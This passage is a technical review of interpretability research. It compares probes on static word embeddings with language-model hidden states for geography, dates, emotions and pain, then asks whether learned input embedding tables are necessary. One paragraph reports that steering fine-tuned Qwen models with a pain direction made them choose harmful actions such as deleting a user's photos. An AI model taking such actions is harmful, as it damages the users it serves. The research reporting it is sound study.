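| Llama 2 7B, layer 0, averaged over the name | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 7B, best deep layer | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Pythia 2.8B, best deep layer | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.70 |

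Llama's averaged input vectors explain over half of the variation in each of the three properties before the model applies any attention. This is slightly more than GloVe vectors explain, and Llama's deep layers explain far more than either.

The score for the last token alone is surprising, because that token is usually only part of the name. The score may reflect naming habits, since an ending like "ville" is more common in some countries than in others. Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that their data contains many more railway stations from the United Kingdom than from any other country, so a probe could learn that names ending in "station" are often British. About a quarter of the places also came with a state or province, as in "Iowa's Dallas County", which would help a probe that uses the averaged vectors.

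Barenholtz looked for words in GloVe that are more similar to the names of places further east or west, to see what a probe could use. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "organising" and "centred", and western places to the names of US universities. Removing the directions spanned by 68 country names lowered R² for latitude by only 0.095, though this was about three times as much as removing the directions spanned by similar random words. The information is therefore spread over many words, as the order of the months was in the experiment by Karkada and colleagues.

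### The right country or the right place within it

Barenholtz then examined what the deep layers' extra accuracy consists of. A predictor that assigns each place the average coordinates of its true country has an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. This is better than any of the models, even though the predictor uses no information about where places lie within a country.

To measure how well the probe places cities within a country, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from both the predictions and the true coordinates, then correlated the results. Suppose two French cities lie at latitudes 43 and 49, and the probe predicts 44 and 48. Subtracting the average of 46 leaves true values of −3 and 3 and predictions of −2 and 2, so the probe has the order right. If it had predicted 46 for both cities, both predictions would become 0 and would not raise the correlation.

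| Vector | Latitude within countries | Longitude within countries | Year of death within centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.12 |

These correlations are low even for Llama. When Barenholtz replaced each of Llama's predictions with its average prediction for the place's true country, R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. The differences Llama predicted between places in the same country therefore added more error than they removed. Barenholtz concludes that the deep layers' advantage is mostly in choosing the right country or century, which richer word associations could also improve.

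This conclusion is weaker for dates. A century is so short compared with the dataset's range of nearly 2,800 years that knowing the century alone gives an R² of 1.00. Half of Llama's predictions are wrong by more than 95 years, and half of GloVe's by more than 175. Even a continuous timeline with errors this large would order people poorly within a century, so the test can't distinguish it from a set of separate centuries.

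The hidden states also contain more information about where places lie within countries than the table suggests. Barenholtz removed everything from Llama's hidden states that a linear map could predict from the country, then trained a new probe on what was left. The correlation within countries rose from 0.35 to 0.55 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.53 for longitude. The original probe had probably missed this information because differences between countries dominate the total error. Also removing the part that static vectors could predict lowered the correlations to 0.46 and 0.39, while removing an equally large random part instead left them at 0.54 and 0.52. So static vectors share some of this information about location within countries, but most of it remains after the part they predict is removed.

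A stricter test leaves whole continents or periods out of the probe's training data. With a continent left out, every method did worse than predicting the average coordinates. With a period left out, R² was −0.11 for GloVe and −0.16 for word2vec, but 0.11 for Pythia and 0.19 for Llama. The language models' advantage is small, but it can't come from training the probe on examples from the same centuries, because the test excludes them.

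### Vectors for whole entities

Averaging the vectors for "Blanche", "of" and "Castile" mixes information about everyone called Blanche with information about Castile. A language model can recognize that the full name refers to one medieval queen. To separate this ability from knowledge of dates and places, Barenholtz used Wikipedia2Vec, a program that gives each Wikipedia article its own static vector. The program trains each vector to predict both the words around links to its article and which other articles are linked with it.

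These entity vectors exist for 89 percent of the places and 63 percent of the figures, which are easier than the rest for every method. On these items, the results were:

| Vector | R², latitude / longitude | Median error for places | R², year of death | Median error for year of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia2Vec, words averaged | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, whole entity | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
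| Pythia 2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The entity vectors match Pythia's R² on places and almost match Llama's on year of death. But Pythia's median error on places is less than half that of the entity vectors. Their R² can still be equal because it depends on squared errors, so a few predictions on the wrong continent can outweigh many precise ones.

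The entity vectors also have two advantages over a language model. Each vector is already tied to a specific entity, while a language model has to work out which entity a name refers to. The vectors are also trained on Wikipedia, the source of the place names. Barenholtz acknowledges both advantages and presents the result as proof of what fixed associations can do, not as a fair comparison. The result suggests that much of what the transformer blocks contribute is identifying the entity, which takes more than averaging its tokens but doesn't require an internal map.

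### Emotions in stories that avoid naming them

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for representations of emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions, and told it not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms. To get the direction for "desperate", they took the average hidden state over the stories about desperation and subtracted the average over the different emotions. They interpret these directions as broad emotion concepts.

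Barenholtz could not test the same stories because Anthropic had not released them. The comparison therefore tests the method rather than Claude's results, using 709 stories about 12 emotions from an independent replication. Those stories were generated with the same instructions but a different model, Qwen2.5 7B.

Barenholtz represented each story by its average word vector and built the emotion directions from such averages. The measure was AUC, the probability that a random story about the emotion scores higher than a random story about a different emotion (0.5 by chance). On topics left out of training, the three static embeddings had AUCs of 0.84 to 0.88. They identified the right emotion out of twelve for 41 to 51 percent of the stories, compared with 8 percent for random guessing. Directions made only from the vectors of the emotion words still had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.80.

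A story written without the word "desperate" still contains other words associated with desperation. In one of the original example stories, a man faces arrest, has lost his job and has been left by his wife, and many of the story's words often appear near "desperate" in other text. Barenholtz found the same with Reddit comments labelled for 27 emotions. Removing every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym lowered the AUC by only about 0.01.

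Another experiment by Sofroniew and colleagues is harder to explain by vocabulary. They changed only the number in sentences such as "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", and the emotion directions responded to whether the dose was dangerous, so the model must be interpreting the number in the context of the sentence.

### Pain and who it happens to

For pain, Barenholtz used the original sentences. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, had written 200 of them, half about physical, psychological, social, moral or cognitive pain. The other half were controls, such as frightening situations and bodily sensations without pain. A second set of 200 used more rigid templates. In 25 open-weight models, the researchers subtracted the average hidden state for the controls from the average for pain, after reducing variation common among the controls. The AUC for separating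 pain from the controls in held-out sentences was:

| Method | Natural sentences | Template sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Best keyword-based classifier | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Static word vectors | 0.85–0.88 | 0.77–0.80 |
| 25 language models | 0.91–1.00 | 0.85–0.94 |

Static vectors account for much of the separation, but they distinguish pain from intense positive experiences poorly, with an AUC of 0.66 to 0.71. Every language model separated the two.

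The directions for pain and fear had an average cosine of 0.12 in the language models. This is weak evidence that the pain direction is specific to pain, because subtracting controls that include fear makes a low cosine likely. When Tagliabue and colleagues built both directions by subtracting neutral sentences instead, the cosine rose to 0.58. Barenholtz found the same pattern in static vectors, where the cosine rose from between −0.01 and 0.05 to between 0.54 and 0.61.

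In a revised version of their study, Tagliabue and colleagues ran their own comparison with four static embeddings. They accept that static embeddings can separate the pain sentences, but argue that they lack other properties of the pain direction in language models. Natural and template sentences give similar pain directions in language models, with an average cosine of 0.61, but not in static embeddings, where the average is between 0.14 and 0.30.

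The researchers also scored conversations in which a user mistreats the model or describes their own suffering. In the language models, mistreatment scored 1.03 standard deviations higher than the user's suffering. In the static embeddings, the difference ranged from −0.44 to 0.30. The static embeddings failed to reproduce the language models' result, as expected, because averaging word vectors discards word order and most information about who is speaking to whom. When the researchers rewrote insults so that users aimed them at themselves, changing "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot", the language models' scores fell about halfway to the level of neutral conversations.

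This is good evidence that the hidden states combine the words with their target, but much weaker evidence that they represent the model's own pain. The researchers took the hidden state just before the model's reply and note that it could represent the pain of whoever is about to speak.

### Whether decoding shows a world model

Barenholtz's argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Some researchers treat successful decoding as evidence that a model represents the world and not just the statistics of words.
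2. Static word embeddings contain only fixed associations from the statistics of words.
3. Simple probes can decode much of the same information from static embeddings.
4. Successful decoding therefore does not, by itself, show that a model has more than such associations.

The experiments support this conclusion, which is compatible with language models having world models. The first step's contrast between a map and statistics is more doubtful. If the theory of Karkada and colleagues is right, word statistics alone can arrange places roughly by their distance from each other. One could reasonably call that arrangement a crude map, and GloVe would then have one too. Gurnee and Tegmark would be right that Llama 2 contains a map, but wrong to treat it as an alternative to statistics.

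Defenders of the stronger claim can cite the deep layers' remaining advantage. Llama 2 7B is more precise than any of the static vectors, and Barenholtz tested no larger model. But better word associations could also produce higher scores, so the size of the advantage doesn't establish the stronger claim. Barenholtz proposes testing items whose names suggest the wrong location or date. St. Petersburg, Florida, would be one example, since the name alone suggests Russia.

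Some recent work still leaves out the comparison with word vectors alone. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) used embeddings from commercial models to order speeches and news by date. They projected each text onto a direction from early to late examples, and for news they also tried directions made from randomly chosen dates. This control can rule out noise as the explanation for the ordering, but not differences in vocabulary. News from 2020 presumably mentions lockdowns far more often than news from 2025, so averaged word vectors might also put much of the news in order.

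Static vectors can't reproduce the evidence from causal experiments, because static vectors have no behaviour to change. Gurnee and Tegmark found a neuron in Llama 2 7B whose activity tracked the release dates of songs, films and books. Fixing the neuron's activity at different values changed the decade the model predicted for a work. Sofroniew and colleagues added emotion directions to the hidden states for activities Claude was choosing between. The "blissful" direction made Claude choose those activities more often, and the "hostile" direction made it choose them less often.

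These experiments show that the models respond to the directions, but a model could also respond to a direction that contains only word associations. Adding a direction also doesn't show that the model normally relies on it. When Tagliabue and colleagues added the pain direction to fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models, the models chose harmful options, such as deleting a user's photos, in 51 to 94 percent of trials, compared with 0 to 5 percent without it. But when the researchers removed the pain direction throughout each of the 25 models, including from the embedding table, 24 responded to hostile conversations essentially as before. The researchers caution that these models had shown no distress in their replies before the removal, so there may have been no visible effect to remove.

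## Why the input layer is a convenient place to start, and whether the model depends on it

The embedding table is easier to study than most other parts of a language model, which helps explain why so much research on word meaning begins there. But being easy to study doesn't make it important, and a model might perform just as well with input vectors that contain no meaning.

### The case for starting with the table

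The argument for starting here has five premises:

1. The table is finite, so a researcher can examine every row.
2. Each row has a readable label, namely its token.
3. A researcher doesn't have to choose a text for the model to process.
4. Lookup is linear.
5. The rows are weights that affect every use of their tokens.

Hidden states lack most of these advantages. Llama 3's 128,256 tokens can form about 10⁵¹ different ten-token texts, and each text has its own hidden states, so researchers can only study a sample. The choice of sample also affects the results, as it did when Tikhomirova and Wulff compared extraction methods.

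Reading the table also takes little compute. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) took the input vectors of Google's Gemma 2 27B directly from the stored weights, without loading the rest of the model. These vectors already contained much of the emotion structure found at layer 31. One signal was nearly absent, with a correlation of 0.179 compared with 0.668 at layer 31, so the table also served as a baseline for measuring what the transformer blocks add.

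In a model with RoPE, measuring a token's embedding row also measures what the first block receives. The linearity of lookup is less important than it seems. Quigley proves that lookup is a linear map on one-hot vectors, but the same is true of any rule that gives each token a fixed vector, however complicated the rule is, because a table could hold its results.

The fifth premise comes from Kozlowski and colleagues, who write that relations between rows "influence all inferences". This is slightly too strong, since a row in a separate input matrix has no effect on a text that doesn't contain its token. For texts that do contain the token, the premise has experimental support, because editing the row for "winter" changed Gemma's answers about winter.

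### Unreadable labels and closed models

Many labels are less helpful than the second premise suggests. Some tokens are fragments such as "appiness", and many others are variants of the same word. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) merged tokens that differ only in capitals, spaces and similar details, which shrank a 128,000-token vocabulary by 23 percent.

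A more basic obstacle is that outsiders can't inspect the tables of closed models, which include the most capable ones. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) reproduces a June 2026 ranking from Arena, a website where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5 came first, and the best open-weight model was 15th. Gemma 4 has the same tokenizer as Google's closed Gemini models, so outsiders can see how Gemini splits a word but not the rows in its table.

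Researchers can't access either the input embeddings or the hidden states of closed models, so the lack of access is no reason to start in a deeper layer. Without that access, conclusions about the strongest models rest on the assumption that they resemble open ones.

### What the first block does to a row

Another objection is that the first block may change the vector so much that the original row hardly matters. In a model like GPT-2, the vector after the first block is

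**h** = **x** + **a** + **m**

where **x** is the vector that enters the block, **a** is the output of attention and **m** is the output of the feed-forward network. The row is still part of the sum, but later blocks receive only the total, and **m** could be much larger than **x**.

If attention added nothing, **m** would depend only on the token and perhaps its position, so each token would have a second fixed vector, produced by the network instead of copied from the table. The first feed-forward network would in effect extend the embedding table, and **x** + **m** would be a better vector to study than **x** alone. Researchers could calculate it by running the first block once for each token in the vocabulary, and they would still have a finite set of vectors, each labelled by its token.

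In practice, attention does add something. After a single block of RoBERTa, the probe that Petersen and Potts trained could already identify some senses of "break". Even so, a token's own meaning can last for several layers. Cheng and colleagues reproduce an example from 2024 in which researchers had a model describe its own hidden state at the last word of "Diana, Princess of Wales":

| Layer | Description of the hidden state at "Wales" |
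|---|---|
| 1–2 | A country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | A country in Europe |
| 4 | A title held by female sovereigns or queens consort |
| 5 | The title of the wife of the Prince of Wales |
| 6 | Diana, Princess of Wales |

For three layers, the descriptions fit the country, the usual meaning of "Wales". This is only one example, but it suggests that the early blocks build on a token's usual meaning rather than discarding it at once.

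Researchers can also study part of the rewriting without running the model. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* combines several matrices in GPT-2's first attention layer into one without changing the results. The table and these weights then determine how strongly one token attends to another. The objection is therefore a good reason to study the first block together with the table, but not to skip the table.

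### Whether cosine is the right measure

Most methods for studying rows rely on cosine similarity, but attention doesn't compare raw rows by their cosines. Many current models first apply RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each dimension by a learned number. In the toy table, "dog" (2, 1, 2) and "saw" (−2, 2, 1) are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. If the learned numbers are 1, 2 and 2, the normalized vectors point in the directions (2, 2, 4) and (−2, 4, 2), and their cosine is 12/24 = 0.5. Attention then multiplies the vectors by learned matrices before comparing them.

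Cosine also ignores a row's length, which can affect the model even when the model normalizes its vectors. *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (Bochkov, 2026) notes that normalization applies to the copy of the vector that attention receives, while the original goes into the running sum. If a block adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to a row of length 32, the row's direction changes by less than 2 degrees, compared with about 48 degrees for a row of length 0.9. Long rows can therefore be harder for the early blocks to change.

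High cosines between related words are still evidence that training arranged the rows by meaning, but they are weaker evidence about which words the model treats as similar. Trained probes are less affected by this problem because they learn their own weight for each dimension, though those weights may not match the ones the model uses.

### Training with fixed input vectors

None of these premises shows that a model needs meaning in its input table. The most direct test is to fix the input vectors at values that contain no learned meaning and train the rest of the model.

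In an earlier study, *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*, Bochkov drew each token in a standard font, shrank the picture to a small square, and turned its pixels into a vector that stayed fixed throughout training. The models had up to 0.5 billion parameters and trained on about 9 billion tokens. Models with fixed vectors and models with ordinary trainable ones had almost identical training losses.

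On MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of academic subjects, one model with fixed vectors scored 22.29 percent and its trainable counterpart scored 11.37 percent. Both scores are below the 25 percent expected from guessing, so they are not evidence about reasoning, although Bochkov suggested that the trainable model did worse because its rows have to represent both a token's form and its meaning. The losses are better evidence that the fixed vectors did little harm.

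The pictures may have contained indirect clues to meaning, since "dog" and "dogs" look alike, so Bochkov trained another model with pictures of random noise. It still learned, but 5 to 10 times more slowly.

Bochkov's *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table* (2026) replaced the pictures with token numbers in binary. The five-word toy vocabulary needs only three binary digits. With the ones digit first, "dog" (token 2) becomes (0, 1, 0), "the" (token 4) becomes (0, 0, 1) and "cat" (token 5) becomes (1, 0, 1). The cosine of "cat" is 0.71 with "the" and 0 with "dog", so similarity depends only on the numbering. The paper's vocabulary had 65,536 tokens, which take 16 digits, and the program repeated each code 64 times to fill the model's 1,024 dimensions.

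Bochkov trained three models with a learned table and three with binary codes, each with about half a billion parameters, and measured their perplexity on new text. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss, so lower is better. Perplexity averaged 2.44 with the learned table and 2.36 with the binary codes. With the codes scrambled by a fixed rule, it was 2.39 after slightly less training. Models with the same type of input differed by almost 5 percent, more than the gap between the two averages, so neither input is clearly better at this size.

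### Results at a larger scale

The October study used models with 1.7 to 1.8 billion parameters and trained each on 100 billion tokens. The table below shows four of its tests. HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, PIQA for the better way to do an everyday task, and ARC-Easy for the answer to a school science question. LAMBADA requires the model to predict the last word of a passage. The scores are percentages:

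| Input vectors | HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned table | 57.8 | 72.7 | 66.0 | 47.7 |
| Binary codes | 52.4 | 70.5 | 61.5 | 42.8 |
| Scrambled binary codes | 51.4 | 71.2 | 60.7 | 42.3 |
| Binary codes, one extra block | 52.9 | 70.5 | 63.5 | 42.9 |
| Binary codes, equal lengths | 53.3 | 71.5 | 64.4 | 44.5 |

All four models with fixed codes did far better than guessing, which would score 25 percent on HellaSwag and 50 percent on PIQA. The model with the learned table scored highest on every test shown. Its lead on PIQA is small enough to be chance, but its leads on HellaSwag and LAMBADA are several times those tests' margins of error. But Bochkov trained only one model of each type, so the exact differences could change with another run.

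Having fewer parameters doesn't explain the gap. The extra block made up about two thirds of the parameters lost with the table, and the model still scored well below the one with a learned table. Giving the codes equal lengths helped more than adding the block on all four tests. This change reduced the length of a typical code from 32 to 0.9. The improvement fits the idea that long input vectors are hard for early blocks to modify, although removing the differences in length between tokens may also have helped.

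The gap didn't close with further training either. Halfway through, the best model with fixed codes was 4.3 points behind on HellaSwag and 1.5 behind on LAMBADA. By the end, it was 4.5 points behind on HellaSwag and 3.2 behind on LAMBADA. After 100 billion tokens, it scored about as well as the model with the learned table had after 48 billion.

The plain binary codes may carry some information. Byte-pair encoding creates tokens for common strings first and usually numbers them in that order, so a code's leading digits can indicate roughly how common the token is. Scrambling the codes makes this information harder to use but lowered most scores only slightly, so frequency probably explains little of the models' success.

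### Where these models learn meaning

A model with fixed input vectors still has to learn what "dog" means, so it has to store that information somewhere else. *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* (2025) points out that if a network's inputs are one-hot vectors, its first weight matrix acts as a learned embedding. Fixing the inputs as one-hot vectors would therefore only move the embedding table into that matrix.

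Binary codes prevent this. A matrix **W** applied to a repeated code **c** gives the same result as a smaller matrix **B** applied to the code itself, and **B** has only 16 columns. With the toy codes, and **b**₁, **b**₂ and **b**₃ for the columns, the results are:

- "dog": **b**₂
- "the": **b**₃
- "cat": **b**₁ + **b**₃

Training can't change **b**₃ to suit "the" without also changing the result for "cat". In the October study, 49,152 tokens share 16 columns, so the first matrix can't hold an independent meaning for each token. The nonlinear feed-forward networks can separate the tokens, because a unit can respond to one particular combination of digits. Much of the word meaning that the table would otherwise hold must then be in the weights of the blocks.

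These models also kept one learned row per token in the output matrix, which had about 100 million parameters in every version. So they still had a table of learned token vectors, even though their input table held no meaning. This experiment couldn't be run unchanged on a model with tied weights, because fixing the input table would also fix the output matrix.

### Useful without being necessary

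The experiments show that a model can learn to use language without any learned meaning in its input vectors. Grindrod and Grindrod conclude that language models require a lexical store. The experiments are a problem for that conclusion if the store has to be the input table, but not if it can be in the blocks or the output matrix.

Bochkov's 2025 study showed that the layers can learn meaning without help from the embedding table, but this doesn't establish its further conclusion that meaning emerges from the layers and is not a property of the table. The layers may not work the same way when the table is also trained, and RoBERTa's clusters are evidence that a trained table does acquire meaning. The October study more carefully concludes that a learned table is useful but not required for the abilities it tested.

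The experiments also don't show whether a finished model such as RoBERTa depends on the meaning in its rows. Its blocks learned to work with those particular rows, so replacing the rows with binary codes would probably ruin the model's output. But that failure wouldn't show that the blocks need meaning, because they would also be unable to recognize the tokens. A better test would remove only the information about meaning, leave each token recognizable, and measure what the model could no longer do.

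### Lookup tables in deeper layers

Some recent models also look up tokens after the input layer. Gemma 3n, which Google released in 2025, introduced per-layer embeddings, which give every token an additional vector for each layer. The two smallest Gemma 4 models have them too. One of these, Gemma 4 E4B, has about 670 million parameters in its input table and 2.8 billion in its per-layer tables, which store 256 numbers for each of 262,144 tokens in each of 42 layers.

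Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme Compression of Per-Layer Embeddings via Cross-Layer Latent Vector Quantization*, describe how a layer uses its vector. It computes a gate **g** from the current hidden state, multiplies the token's vector **e** by the gate entry by entry, and applies a matrix **W**:

**W**(**g** ⊙ **e**)

The result, after scaling and normalization, goes into the hidden state. The token's vector is the same in every text, but the gate depends on context. If one entry for "bank" related to money and another to rivers, the gate could let through only the one that fits the text.

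Liu and colleagues tested how much Gemma 4 E4B depends on these per-layer tables by replacing every vector with the average for its layer. Accuracy fell from 92.9 to 43.5 percent on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems. On GPQA Diamond, which contains difficult science questions with four options, it fell from 56.9 to 23.0 percent, no better than guessing. They left the ordinary input table unchanged, so the model could still identify every token. The model therefore depends on information about individual tokens in the per-layer tables, though that information need not be about meaning.

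A token's 42 vectors also seem to have a lot in common. The researchers compressed them into a single 161-byte code, which each layer decodes in its own way, and the model kept 97.8 percent of its performance across seven benchmarks. When they used a separate code for each layer, with nearly the same total storage, it kept 79.3 percent. The per-layer tables may therefore work more like one dictionary that each layer uses differently than like 42 different dictionaries.

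Related designs vary in how much they rely on separate tables. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) has no separate per-layer tables and calculates each layer's extra vector from the main input vector, which gives every layer direct access to the input row. *STEM* (2026) instead puts a much wider table inside the feed-forward network, with rows as wide as that network's inner layer. In one Gemma 3n model, the inner layer has 16,384 numbers, compared with 256 in a per-layer vector.

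### Tables for short phrases

Engram, a design from DeepSeek and Peking University that Cheng and colleagues describe, looks up short phrases instead of single tokens. The 27-billion-parameter version does this at layers 2 and 15:

1. It takes the current token together with the one or two tokens before it.
2. A fixed formula, called a hash, turns each of these phrases into row numbers in large tables.
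3. The model retrieves the rows and compares them with the current hidden state.
4. The better they match, the more of their content it adds to the hidden state.

The match was strong at the end of phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "Princess of Wales". With Engram, the model's hidden states at layer 5 were most similar to those at about layer 12 of a comparable model without it, which suggests that the model needed fewer layers to assemble names and phrases. Engram can also provide entries for words that have no row in the input table. For example, if "unhappiness" is split into "un", "h" and "appiness", it is short enough for a single lookup.

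When Cheng and colleagues switched off the Engram tables in a trained model, it kept 81 to 93 percent of its scores on reading comprehension but only 29 to 44 percent on tests of factual knowledge. The largest drop was on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Yet a model of the same total size trained without Engram scored 48.8 on TriviaQA, against 50.7 for the model with it. The trained model depended heavily on its tables for facts that the other model had learned to store elsewhere. An input table could likewise be essential to one model even if another can do without it.

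Alibaba uses a similar design in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. According to *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), the model has 125 billion parameters, plus another 51 billion in phrase tables that feed into layer 2. Larger phrase vocabularies kept lowering the model's loss, but its accuracy on other tests stopped rising.

In models like these, the input table is not the only lexicon. The extra tables share some of its advantages for researchers because they are also finite sets of weights that exist independently of any text. Each row of a per-layer table belongs to one token, so researchers could cluster and probe these tables much as they do the input table. Engram's rows are harder to interpret because the hash can assign unrelated phrases to the same row, leaving that row without a single readable label.
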